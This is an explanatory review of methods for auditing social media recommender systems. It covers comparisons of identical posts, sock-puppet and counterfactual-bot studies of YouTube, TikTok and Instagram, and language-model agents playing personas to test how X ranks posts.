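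Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained visibility because of how they behaved and the attention they got from Musk, rather than because of their politics as such. If a ranker promotes provocative tweets and one side posts more of them, that side gets more exposure even if politics plays no part in the ranking. This explanation fits the data, but left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral ones in the same model, so some political difference remained. The link with agitation may also be partly circular, because the researchers judged each account by the tweets that appeared in the feeds, many of which the ranker had selected. They say their findings aren't necessarily causal.

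### Comparing identical posts

Accounts differ in what they post, which makes it hard to tell whether a ranker favours the author or the text. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, avoided this problem by looking for posts with identical text. They recorded the top 50 posts of public feeds on Bluesky about every ten minutes from February to April 2026. In 250 feeds, they found 64,853 sets of identical posts that different authors had published within two hours of each other. Most were headlines, fan hashtags or greetings.

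In 33% of the sets, one copy made the list and another didn't. When one author had appeared in that feed before and the other hadn't, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Newcomers who had more followers than the other author still lost 74% of the time.

Each post is compared with another copy of the same post, so differences in wording can't explain the gap. But Wang and Singhal couldn't see the rules of most of the feeds. A feed that accepts only certain authors would produce the same pattern, and its subscribers might want that restriction.

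### Effects that totals run together

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the ranker rather than from users' own preferences. The chronological feed accounts for which people a user follows, but Milli and colleagues point out that users may prefer the more emotional posts from those people and have no way to ask for them. A ranker that learned this preference would amplify emotion by showing users posts they would have chosen anyway.

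Users' choices also affect what happens after an exposure. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that learns from the choices of similar users. Users who blindly followed its suggestions ended up with niche content, where extreme material tends to be. Users who chose for themselves rarely picked such content, and the recommender could then learn to show less of it. Counting what a system offers is therefore a poor way to estimate what people watch.

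The ratio also combines the effect of reordering posts with the effect of adding or removing them. Suppose a user's chronological feed has 100 posts, 10 of them political. The platform keeps all of them and adds 50 posts by strangers, 8 of them political. The share rises from 10% to 12%, an amplification ratio of 20%, even though the platform hasn't moved any of the original posts up or down. To measure reordering alone, the auditor has to compare only posts that could have appeared in both feeds, such as those by accounts the user follows.

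The share of one kind of content can rise even when nobody sees more of it. If 18 of 100 posts are political and 40 of the non-political posts disappear, the political share goes from 18% to 30%. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) reports a shift of this kind after Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions". Among posts from the pages and groups that the study's 1,115 participants followed, the political share rose because non-political posts declined. The data cover what those sources posted, not what the ranker showed, so they can't establish that the ranker caused the decline. An auditor can catch such shifts by reporting the number of posts along with the share.

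A pooled effect is an average over all users, so it can also hide changes that cancel out. If a ranker adds five political posts per hundred to half of its users' feeds and removes five per hundred from the other half, the pooled effect is zero although every feed has changed. Morosini and colleagues measured effects on X that cancelled out in this way. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi also found differences between groups on Twitter in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023). Among tweets from accounts that far-left participants followed, the ranker amplified those from far-left accounts by about 22%. The estimate for those from right-leaning accounts was −11%, though its error bar included zero.

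An effect confined to a small group is hard to find even if nothing cancels it. If the rise from 10.0% to 10.2% affects only a tenth of users, the overall rate rises to 10.02%, and detecting that takes about 35 million independent exposures per feed. An auditor who knew which users to examine would need only 356,000 per feed from that group. An auditor who doesn't know might test twenty groups, but at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm even if the ranker treats them all alike. Lowering the threshold to 0.25% per group brings the overall risk of a false alarm back to about 5%, but requires nearly twice as many exposures from each group.

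## How do sock-puppet audits work, and when do they mislead?

A bias that affects only a small group of users is hard to find in totals. An auditor can instead create fake accounts, called sock puppets, make them behave like members of that group, and record what the platform shows them. A script usually runs the accounts, but a language model can too. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) point out in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that sock-puppet audits don't need the platform's cooperation, but that most platforms' terms of service forbid them and the puppets may not behave like real users.

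### From paired testers to scripted accounts

Sock-puppet auditing comes from studies of discrimination. To test a landlord, fair-housing groups in the United States send two people, one Black and one white, who report the same income and ask about the same flat. If landlords repeatedly offer flats to the white testers but not the Black ones, the groups have evidence of discrimination without knowing what any landlord was thinking. Researchers have tested employers similarly, by sending job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

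In 2014, Christian Sandvig and three colleagues adapted this approach to internet platforms in their paper *Auditing Algorithms*. They reviewed five audit designs. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024), a sock-puppet study of abortion videos on YouTube, lists them as reading the code, asking users about their experience, sending the platform repeated queries, running sock puppets, and hiring people to use the platform.

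Unlike human testers, who already have a race and a sex when they meet a landlord, a new account has hardly any traits. The auditor has to create them through what the account watches, follows or searches for. If the platform doesn't detect this behaviour, the audit compares two groups of accounts that the ranker can't distinguish.

### How an audit runs

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, divide an audit into three steps.

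1. Build a profile. The script watches a set of training videos, for example from left-wing channels. On other platforms, it may follow accounts instead.
2. Record the recommendations. On YouTube, the puppet opens a starting video, called the seed, and saves the list of videos that YouTube recommends next to it. It then opens one of these, saves the new list, and so on.
3. Compare groups. The auditor tests whether puppets with different profiles got different recommendations.

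The second step produces a tree of possible paths that no auditor can explore in full. Each video comes with at least 40 recommendations, so there are more than 10<sup>16</sup> ten-step paths. Each path needs its own puppet, because every video a puppet watches can change the recommendations it gets later. Chandio and colleagues followed five paths in each tree.

An auditor has to run the puppets they want to compare at the same time. If the left-wing puppets ran on Monday and the right-wing ones on Tuesday, after a big political speech, news of the speech could account for the whole difference between them. Chandio and colleagues kept their puppets within a few seconds of each other at every step and ran them all from one location, since platforms may recommend different things in different places.

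The auditor also has to run several identical puppets, because recommendations are partly random and platforms test new versions of their rankers on only some accounts. Suppose two identical left-wing puppets have only 70% of their recommendations in common, while a left-wing and a right-wing puppet have 65% in common. Then 30 of the 35 percentage points of difference between the left-wing and right-wing puppets would have appeared without any difference in politics.

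### 100,000 puppets on YouTube

The largest of these studies tested the common fear at the time that YouTube led people towards extreme videos. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 puppets in five groups, from very left to very right. Each puppet watched 100 videos from its group, for 30 seconds each.

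To find a video's political slant, the researchers looked up Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many well-known left-wing (*L*) and right-wing (*R*) figures those users followed. The slant was

(R − L) / (R + L),

which runs from −1 to +1. A video whose sharers followed 15 right-wing figures and 5 left-wing ones would score 0.5. Videos beyond −0.6 or +0.6 counted as very left or very right.

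After training, each puppet recorded its YouTube homepage. It then opened one of its training videos and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

| | Very-left puppets | Very-right puppets |
|---|---|---|
| First homepage video was from the same extreme | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| First homepage video was from the same side | 77% | 81.7% |
| First homepage video was from the other side | 16.2% | 8.3% |
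| Average slant of same-extreme videos, start of the trail | −0.75 | +0.77 |
| Average slant of same-extreme videos, end of the trail | −0.79 | +0.79 |

YouTube therefore mostly recommended videos that matched a puppet's politics, but the videos hardly became more extreme along the trail. For very-right puppets, however, very-right videos were 37% more common at the end of the trail than at the start. There was no such increase for very-left puppets.

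Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic, such as those spreading conspiracy theories or white nationalism. The share of these recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the puppets got at least one. The researchers' lists covered fewer of the channels that appeared deeper in the trail, so the true share there may have been higher.

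The puppets played every "up next" video, and Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click on. Their results show where YouTube's recommendations would have led a user who always followed them.

### What would the user have watched anyway?

Replying to audits of this kind in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors cannot infer a recommender's effect from biased recommendations unless they know what the user would have watched anyway. Suppose a puppet that follows recommendations watches 14 far-right videos out of 60. If the person it imitates would have chosen 20 without recommendations, the recommender has made that person's viewing more moderate.

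The researchers also objected to the profiles in earlier audits, some of which contained far more extreme content than any real user watches. They took their own profiles from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. From people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, they drew histories of 120 consecutive videos. They chose 125 of these people as "focal users", of whom 32 watched mostly centrist news and 93 watched a lot of far-right news. Heavy far-right viewers accounted for only about 1% of all the histories, so a random sample of 125 would have included hardly any.

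For each focal user, four bots watched the first 60 videos of the history, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. Then they separated for another 60 videos:

- The control bot kept copying the real user.
- One bot always chose the "up next" video.
- One chose at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar, the list next to the current video.
- One chose at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

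The researchers use the term "counterfactual bots" for the three bots that switched to a rule. They ran the experiment two or three times for most users, which produced 1,304 trajectories.

On average, the rule-following bots watched less partisan content than the control bots. The difference was small for centrist users and grew by roughly 0.3 standard deviations of the partisanship score for every ten additional far-right videos among the first 60. The bots that used the homepage moved furthest towards moderate content. Results were similar for far-left users, and when the bots for the heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to those viewers' favourite channels.

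A second experiment measured how quickly recommendations change after a user's viewing habits change. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. After about 30 more videos, their sidebars looked like those of someone who had never watched far-right content. The homepage took longer, and a few far-right videos still appeared there 90 videos after the switch. When the bots watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar changed just as fast but the homepage changed more slowly.

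Both studies are too old to show how YouTube's current system behaves. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in early 2023 and note that YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce viewing of borderline content. Their results therefore can't show whether earlier accusations were right.

### Is a real user's path a fair control?

The control bot was meant to show what users watch when they follow their own preferences, but the real users were seeing YouTube's recommendations when they made those choices. If the user who watched 20 far-right videos out of 60 would have found only 10 on a YouTube without a recommender, then the recommender doubled their far-right viewing. The experiment would still count the recommender as a moderating influence, because the bot that followed recommendations watched only 14.

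Hosseinmardi and colleagues mention this feedback loop in their introduction, but then treat the user's path as a measure of "exogenous" preferences, meaning preferences that come from outside the system. No bot in the experiment shows what anyone would have watched without recommendations, so subtracting one path from the other doesn't separate the user's preferences from the recommender's influence.

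The experiment's narrower finding is that someone who had already watched a certain set of videos and then let YouTube make every choice would have seen less partisan content than someone who kept choosing as the real user did. This is good evidence that YouTube was not drawing passive viewers towards extremes in 2023. It does not show whether recommendations had helped form the users' tastes in earlier years.

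The comparison has weaknesses even for the narrower question. The control bots followed a recorded path and couldn't react to the new recommendations they received. To save time, all the bots went through several months of viewing in two or three days. The researchers also scored whole channels instead of single videos, so they would have missed a move from a channel's mild videos to its extreme ones.

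Another option is a control that doesn't copy anyone. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) used twenty Twitter accounts, created in 2022, each initially interested in one candidate for US office. Some of the accounts followed people Twitter suggested. The others ignored the suggestions and followed people their existing contacts had retweeted, favoring those retweeted often. According to Efstratiou and colleagues' summary, the accounts that ignored Twitter's suggestions ended up with more uniform networks. This control doesn't depend on any one user's past, but the platform still influences it, because people often retweet what the ranked feed has shown them.

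### How the set-up changes the result

Studies have disagreed about whether YouTube's recommender leans left or right. Chandio and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the studies used different methods. They trained puppets on 32 videos that were either mainstream or niche, then started them from a mainstream or niche seed video. The niche videos included conspiracy theories and had few views.

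The table shows how much each change altered the average views of the recommended videos, beyond the variation among identical puppets.

| Change | Held constant | Effect on average views |
|---|---|---|
| Training videos, niche to mainstream | Mainstream seed | 0.84 million |
| Training videos, niche to mainstream | Niche seed | 1.82 million |
| Seed video, niche to mainstream | Mainstream training | 1.51 million |
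| Seed video, niche to mainstream | Niche training | 2.87 million |

A single seed video thus had a larger effect than 32 training videos. Recommendations also became less popular along the trail, averaging 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth. YouTube's sidebar recommendations seem to depend heavily on what the user has just watched, which fits the quick changes that Hosseinmardi and colleagues found there. An auditor who finds niche videos at the end of a long trail may therefore be measuring the choice of seed and the length of the trail more than the puppet's profile. However, Chandio and colleagues tested only two seeds, and others could have larger or smaller effects.

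They also tested several ways to reduce the work an audit takes. It made no significant difference whether puppets logged into a YouTube account or just kept cookies, whether they watched all or only part of a training video, or whether they clicked on a recommendation or loaded its address directly. Clearing an account's watch history removed much of the effect of its training, so auditors can probably reuse accounts.

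Some of these shortcuts have better evidence than others, because most of the tests compared only four trees with four others. For clicking against loading the address, the error bar ran from −0.6 to +0.6 million views, which rules out an effect as large as the seed's. For watching half of each video against a quarter, it ran from −3.5 to +1.5 million, so the test could have missed a large effect. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also disagree about logging in. They used logged-in accounts throughout because, in their trials, logged-out browsing affected how closely the recommendations resembled the watch history.

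On social networks, the auditor must also choose how many accounts each puppet follows and how far it scrolls. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined both choices in *Auditing the audits* (2024) with a simulation of Twitter. They trained models to predict likes and retweets from the feeds of 739 volunteers, then built ranked and chronological feeds for 6,363 real French accounts over 15 days.

Puppets that follow few accounts understate the ranker's effect, because they give it fewer posts to choose from. Three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts. In the simulation, an audit with puppets that followed 10 to 100 accounts would have found a median post age of 2.8 hours in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours in the ranked one, a ratio of less than two. With realistic numbers of followed accounts, the medians were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours, a ratio of nearly six.

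Short sessions have the opposite effect. By one measure of how varied the authors were, the ranked feed was 40% less varied than the chronological one when users read only ten posts, but only 30% less varied when sessions were a realistic length. Because the two errors can offset each other, an audit that gets both settings wrong may still come close to the right answer by luck.

The choice of profiles matters too. On average across all users, the simulated ranker seemed to favour the political right, much as Huszár and colleagues had found on Twitter itself. But when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti split the users by political leaning, it mostly favoured politicians from each user's own side. For example, far-left users saw 42% more tweets by communist members of parliament than in the chronological feed and 31% fewer by members of the centrist governing party. However, the ranker also showed far-left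 users more tweets from some far-right politicians, who shared their hostility to elites. A puppet audit with only a "left" and a "right" profile would miss this.

Researchers can change one setting at a time in the simulation, but it is much simpler than Twitter. It contained no posts from strangers, and its ranker didn't learn from what the simulated users did.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Recent audits have asked narrower questions for which a fair control is easier to build. TikTok has a button that marks a video "Not Interested", and some users complain that it doesn't work. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested it in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* with cloned accounts, which are new accounts given a copy of another account's viewing history. The clones start with the same history, so if one skips cooking videos and another marks them "Not Interested", any consistent difference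 between their later feeds comes from that choice.

The researchers first checked that cloning worked. An account that had watched cooking videos received about as many new cooking videos as each of its four clones, and all five received far more than accounts with no history.

The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. The researchers did five runs for each topic, and each run had three phases of 200 videos.

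1. Show interest. An account searched for the topic, watched 25 videos from the results and then watched every video on the topic that appeared in its feed. In example runs, 44.5% of the feed was soon about cooking or betting and 38% about fitness. For accounts that skipped everything, the shares were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for the other topics.
2. Show disinterest. Two clones skipped all videos. Two others watched videos on the topic but then marked them "Not Interested".
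3. Relapse. One clone of each pair began watching the topic again, while its twin continued to show disinterest.

In a separate test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that used the button. The 4.75% share was not significantly different from the share for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. In the main experiment, the button reduced the tested topic's share of the feed significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs.

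When accounts started watching the topic again, the topic came back in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had skipped and in 5 of 15 for those that had used the button. A run counted as a relapse if the account saw significantly more of the topic than its twin. With 200 videos each and the researchers' strict threshold, a rise from 10 videos to 20 wouldn't have counted, so the results may have missed weaker relapses. Whether a relapse is a fault is also debatable. A user who returns to cooking videos may have changed their mind, but someone trying to stop gambling may have wanted the earlier request to stand.

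This control avoids the problem with the YouTube bots, because the researchers chose the behaviour of both twins and didn't need to know what a real person would have watched. But no real person behaves like either twin. The accounts simulated interest in a single topic, never liked or shared anything, and kept rejecting every video on the topic. They also relied on a language model to recognise the topic from a video's description, and in a check against human raters the model missed about a fifth of cooking videos. Kaplan and colleagues say their results don't contradict users who find the button ineffective, since a reduction can be statistically significant and still be smaller than people expect.

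### The order of comments

TikTok also ranks the comments under each video. Yan and Wu (2026) created 25 accounts for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* to find out whether people with different politics see different comments. They trained ten accounts to appear left-leaning and ten to appear right-leaning, and left five untrained for comparison.

In a pilot, accounts that only watched partisan videos did not develop clearly political feeds. The researchers therefore had each account search for well-known partisan channels, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watch 50 of their videos a day for at least three days. An account passed if more than 35% of the videos TikTok then recommended to it were political, and more of those political videos matched its intended leaning than opposed it. Seventeen accounts passed. Without this check, an auditor might have compared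 the comments shown to accounts that TikTok wasn't treating as political, and concluded that politics made no difference.

In April 2025, the 17 accounts and the five untrained ones opened 65 videos about the 2024 US election whose comments included many from both sides. For every pair of accounts, Yan and Wu measured how much the top ten comments differed. They ranked all the pairs from most similar to most different and calculated

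R = (r<sub>B</sub> − r<sub>W</sub>) / (N(N − 1)/4),

where *r*<sub>B</sub> is the average rank of pairs from different groups, *r*<sub>W</sub> the average rank of pairs from the same group, and *N* the number of accounts. If every left–right pair differs more than every pair within a group, R is 1. If politics makes no difference, R is close to 0. The formula thus builds in the comparison with identical puppets that any audit needs.

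All the accounts saw nearly the same comments. The order was also similar on most videos, but R was above 0.25 on more than a quarter of videos. The order differed most between left- and right-leaning accounts on videos where one side dominated the comments.

It is less clear whether TikTok moves comments that a user agrees with to the top. Only five videos had both a strongly personalised order and enough comments from each side to check, and all five came from one channel. On some of them, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments in higher positions, while the pattern for left-leaning comments was mixed. Yan and Wu made 100 comparisons (ten positions on five videos, for two kinds of comment), so they should expect about five false alarms at the usual 5% threshold. They call this part of their work exploratory.

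### One account on Instagram

News reports often rely on much smaller tests. In November 2026, Maggie Harrison Dupré, a reporter for the technology site Futurism, created a new Instagram account and searched for terms such as "synagogue", "rabbi" and "Judaism" (*I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms*, 2026). The results mixed posts about Jewish culture with antisemitic ones. She tapped on some of the posts and looked through several accounts that shared antisemitic material, but didn't like or follow anything. Antisemitic posts appeared in her home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour.

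She was following up *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026), a report by the Nexus Project, an American group that studies antisemitism. The group had searched for "synagogue" from a new account and watched a few of the suggested videos. In less than an hour, nearly the whole feed was antisemitic. Benson (2026) reports in *Instagram algorithm pushes users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog warns* that another watchdog had made a similar accusation in June.

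A single account is enough to show that something can happen. Meta's rules forbid claims that Jewish people control finance, politics or the media, but Instagram recommended posts making such claims to an account less than an hour old.

The test can't show how often this happens. If only 5% of accounts that behaved the same way got such a feed, a reporter who tried once would still have a 5% chance of getting one. By the usual statistical standard, one account can therefore rule out only rates below about 5%. If ten identical accounts all got such a feed, that would rule out rates below about 74%. The Nexus Project's similar experience makes a fluke less likely, but a tester whose feed stays harmless has no story to publish, so the published cases may not be typical.

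The audit can't identify the cause either. Harrison Dupré searched for neutral terms and also opened antisemitic posts, and the ranker may have responded mainly to the opened posts. Meta replied that creating an account to engage with certain content is "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". This is a fair objection to treating the result as a typical user's experience, though people do search for "synagogue" out of curiosity, and some of them will tap on a shocking post.

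Meta responded differently to the Nexus Project, saying that the report contained inaccuracies and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had remained consistent since 2025, according to a statement quoted in *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). But a steady overall rate is compatible with the group's findings. If one user in 10,000 had a feed made up entirely of hateful posts and everyone viewed the same number of posts, those feeds would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall share.

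An auditor could find out more with a few dozen new accounts running at the same time. Some would search for terms about Judaism, some would search for similar terms about another religion, and some would not search at all. Within each group, half would open the hateful posts they came across and half would scroll past them. Someone who didn't know which account was which would then count the antisemitic posts in each feed.

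## Can AI agents stand in for human users in an audit?

A script can easily make an account search for a term, open a post or scroll past it, but it is less useful for finding out whether a platform treats people differently because of who they seem to be. Suppose an auditor creates accounts for a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old, gives each the viewing habits typical of that age, and finds more angry political posts in the older user's feed. Because the birth date and the habits changed together, the auditor can't tell which one affected the ranking. Audits with volunteers have the same problem, because people of different ages also behave differently.

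In their 2024 audit of X, Morosini and colleagues separated the two by having a language model run the accounts. They wrote personas, which are descriptions of imaginary users, and gave them to the model as fixed instructions. Many accounts shared each persona, but some differed in one signal, a trait that the platform can see or guess. For example, the model might play the same 35-year-old on two accounts, one with a matching birth date and one whose birth date makes the user 70.

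The quantity they estimated is

Δ = E[Y | s<sub>1</sub>, π] − E[Y | s<sub>0</sub>, π].

Here *Y* is something the auditor measures in the feed, such as the share of toxic posts, and E is its average over many accounts. The signal takes the values *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>0</sub>, and π is the behaviour rule, which is the same on both sides. An ordinary audit subtracts E[Y | s<sub>0</sub>, π<sub>0</sub>] from E[Y | s<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>1</sub>], so its result mixes the effects of the signal and the behaviour.

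The same rule can still lead to different actions. If X shows more quarrels to the account with the older birth date, the model reacts to those quarrels and X adapts to its reactions. Δ includes the effects of this loop.

### Fourteen imaginary Americans

The researchers drew each persona's age, gender, race, education and home city from US population statistics. For politics, they used nine voter types, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives" and "Outsider Left", defined by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Eight of the 14 personas leaned left and six leaned right.

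GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, operated all the accounts. It first chose whom to follow from X's list of suggested accounts. Then, from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November, each account had eight ten-minute sessions a day, four on the ranked feed and four on the chronological one. GPT-4o could like each post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore the post.

The researchers planned to run 1,120 accounts, 80 for each persona. Twenty would match the persona, and three other groups of 20 would each differ from it in age, gender or location. They changed age through the birth date, gender through the display name, and location by connecting through an internet address in another state. Many accounts failed X's checks at sign-up, so only 826 ran, or about 15 per group. The researchers recorded over 200,000 exposures.

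The table gives the amplification ratios, with 95% error bars in brackets. A polarizing post is one that sets groups against each other, for instance by blaming one of them.

| Type of post | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) | +80.3% (50.4 to 109.7) | −4.0% (−16.7 to 12.0) |
| Polarizing | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) | +36.9% (26.6 to 46.6) | +25.8% (14.7 to 43.1) |
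| Right-leaning | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) | +22.3% (11.5 to 34.2) | +24.5% (16.2 to 37.2) |
| Left-leaning | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) | −1.4% (−10.9 to 8.9) | −17.0% (−28.5 to −5.5) |
| By widely followed authors | +3.4% (−6.1 to 16.7) | −11.0% (−12.8 to −9.0) | +38.4% (30.3 to 46.8) |

Left-leaning accounts saw far more toxic posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while right-leaning accounts saw no significant difference, so the overall figure for toxic posts doesn't describe either group.

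Right-leaning posts gained about equally with both groups, so X wasn't simply giving users more of what they agreed with. The ranker may favour right-leaning posts in general, or those posts may have been unusually popular in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory.

Studies of real users have found similar patterns. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a 2023 experiment, the ranked feed contained 19.9% more conservative posts than the chronological one, close to the 23.3% that the agents recorded. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that X served more provocative posts to Democrats in the study by Epstein and colleagues, though the reason is unclear.

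The split by political leaning is less certain than its error bars suggest. Morosini and colleagues drew their bootstrap samples from the personas, and with only six right-leaning personas, this method tends to make error bars too narrow. Also, three of the six were "Ambivalent Right", a fairly young and moderate type whose members are more likely to feel cold than warm toward Trump.

### Effects that vanish in the average

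The researchers tested the signals by estimating how much the additive difference between the two feeds changed with age, gender and location. They did this for the types of post in the table and for political posts in general, which gave 18 pooled effects. Only two were significant at the usual 5% level. An older birth date added 0.8 toxic posts per hundred, and a more urban location removed 1.6 polarizing ones. Neither effect was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

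The researchers then estimated the effects separately for each persona. Of these 252 effects, 26 passed the threshold, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The comparison is rough because the outcomes overlap (every right-leaning post is also a political one). For each of the six types of post, they also tested all 42 effects (14 personas times three signals) jointly. All six tests rejected the hypothesis that every effect was zero.

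Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to the signals differently for different personas. The joint tests alone don't prove this, since they would also reject if a signal had the same effect on every persona. But a uniform effect should have appeared in the pooled estimates, unless it was small. Together, the two results suggest that the effects differ across personas and largely cancel out when pooled.

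The sign of an individual effect does not alone show whether men or women gained. Eight personas changed from a man's name to a woman's and six changed the other way, so even a uniform effect of gender would look positive for some personas and negative for others. The pooled estimates account for the direction of the change.

An auditor who reported only averages would have found almost no sign that X treats people differently by age, gender or location. A platform could truthfully publish those averages while treating some groups unequally. But 15 accounts per group are too few to show which personas X treated worse, and the researchers call this part of their work exploratory. An auditor could use the joint test to flag possible unequal treatment, then run many new accounts for two or three personas with suspicious results.

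A missing effect can also mean that X never detected the signal. X doesn't ask users for their gender, so the test depended on X inferring it from the name. One of the 14 location changes was from California to California, and since the researchers controlled the IP address only by state, X probably detected no change.

### When agents need to be realistic

GPT-4o engaged with posts on X far more often than people usually do on social media. In more than 240,000 decisions, it opened the replies under 57% of posts, liked 6%, and followed only 13 authors. Its instructions asked it to act on at least one in every five posts, but it handled each post separately and couldn't remember what it had done before. It acted on 63% of posts. According to Narayanan, people on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them.

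AI agents can also send signals by accident. *The adventures of AI agents on social media*, by the advertising company WPP, notes that a model may take four to eight seconds to respond to a post. A platform that measures how long users linger could record this delay as interest in every post. Agents also struggle to control viewing time deliberately. In *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that none of the leading models they tested matched people at deciding what to watch and for how long.

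Morosini and colleagues argue that such oddities matter little in their tests of a signal, because both groups of accounts share them. A bias that adds the same amount to each group's result cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. The agents only have to be consistent, and realistic enough for X to personalise their feeds.

This works for showing that X responds to a birth date, but less well for estimating how strongly X responds when the user is a person. The bias cancels only if it is the same size for every birth date, and the study's results suggest that a signal's effect depends on the persona, and therefore perhaps on behaviour. An agent that opens replies under most posts might trigger an age effect that ordinary users never experience, or hide one that they do.

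The difference between left- and right-leaning accounts depends much more on realism, because the two groups followed different rules, so errors in how the agents behave don't cancel out. If GPT-4o portrays left-leaning Americans as people who open the replies under toxic posts, X will learn to show those accounts more toxic posts. The 80% figure would then partly reflect GPT-4o's stereotype. The researchers could check this by comparing how often each group opened those replies. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) presents evidence against the common assumption that models with personas reproduce the attitudes of real groups. The agents also couldn't write replies, which is how many real users engage with posts they dislike.

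The overall amplification ratios lie between these cases. The researchers directly compared the two feeds of each of the 826 accounts, so the ratios are valid for those accounts. Their size for real users depends on how closely the agents resembled those users.

All the accounts were new, which limits all these conclusions. The ranked feed contained 48% more polarizing posts than the chronological one on the first day, but 32% more over the whole period. The ratios had settled by the end of the first week. X evidently adapts to a new user within days, but an audit of three and a half weeks can't show how it treats someone who has used it for ten years. X may also have relied more on the birth date than it normally would, because it had so little behaviour to go on.

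Timing also matters. In November 2024, 38% of posts in the chronological feeds were political. Caki (2026), in *Comparing Algorithmic Curation Across Social Media Platforms Using Sock Puppet Agents*, ran automated accounts from December 2025 to May 2026, and only 20.7% of the posts X showed to accounts without political signals were political. The two sets of accounts differ too much for an exact comparison, but an election month is clearly a special case.

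Audit findings can go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits that used automated accounts, called sock puppets, and got substantially different results after three years. The researchers also obtained TikTok's own data about their puppets, which suggested that the recommender sometimes ignored likes and follows. Auditors whose agents click "like" should therefore check, where possible, that the platform has counted those likes.

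### Learning from real people

A newer model might play a persona better than GPT-4o did, but a written description may not contain enough information to predict what someone will do. *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded two people watching 1,719 short videos and trained a small model to predict how long each would watch. On an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, the untrained model scored 1.16 for the first person, even with a detailed persona based on an interview. Training cut the error to 0.62, and removing the persona from the trained model raised it only to 0.63. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) also recommends real records of behaviour over descriptions, based on tests in which models predicted users' comments.

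Even the trained model was not very accurate. Its predictions for the first person were off by an average of 5.1 seconds, and half of that person's views lasted five seconds or less. For the second person, training didn't reduce the average error in seconds.

Zhao and colleagues then ran their agents on three Chinese video platforms. Over 800 videos on Bilibili, the number of categories in a run of 50 videos fell by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other. To test whether users could escape a narrow feed, the researchers reversed the agents' habits so that they skipped what they used to watch. The mix of topics changed most on Bilibili for both agents. It changed least on Kuaishou for one agent and on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, for the other. But the researchers didn't run twin accounts that kept the old habits, so some of the change may have been ordinary variation.

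Researchers can also simulate the platform itself, which lets them test changes without affecting anyone. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed feeds of 40 real tweets to 13,835 AI agents. News accounted for 1.1% of the agents' actions in the ordinary feed, 7.6% when two news posts replaced others at random, and 40.8% when those two posts were in first and third place.

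A study with people had also found that adding news increased attention to it, but Li and colleagues had no human study against which to check the much larger effect of position. Their agents read all 40 posts in one request, so the position effect may partly reflect how models process long inputs. The researchers recommend using such simulations to choose what to test on people, not to replace those tests.

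### A simpler job for the model

An auditor can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the model a narrower task. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, decided only whether a video matched the account's assigned topic and opinion. The account watched each matching video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Most accounts did the same with cooking videos, and they skipped everything else after a second or two.

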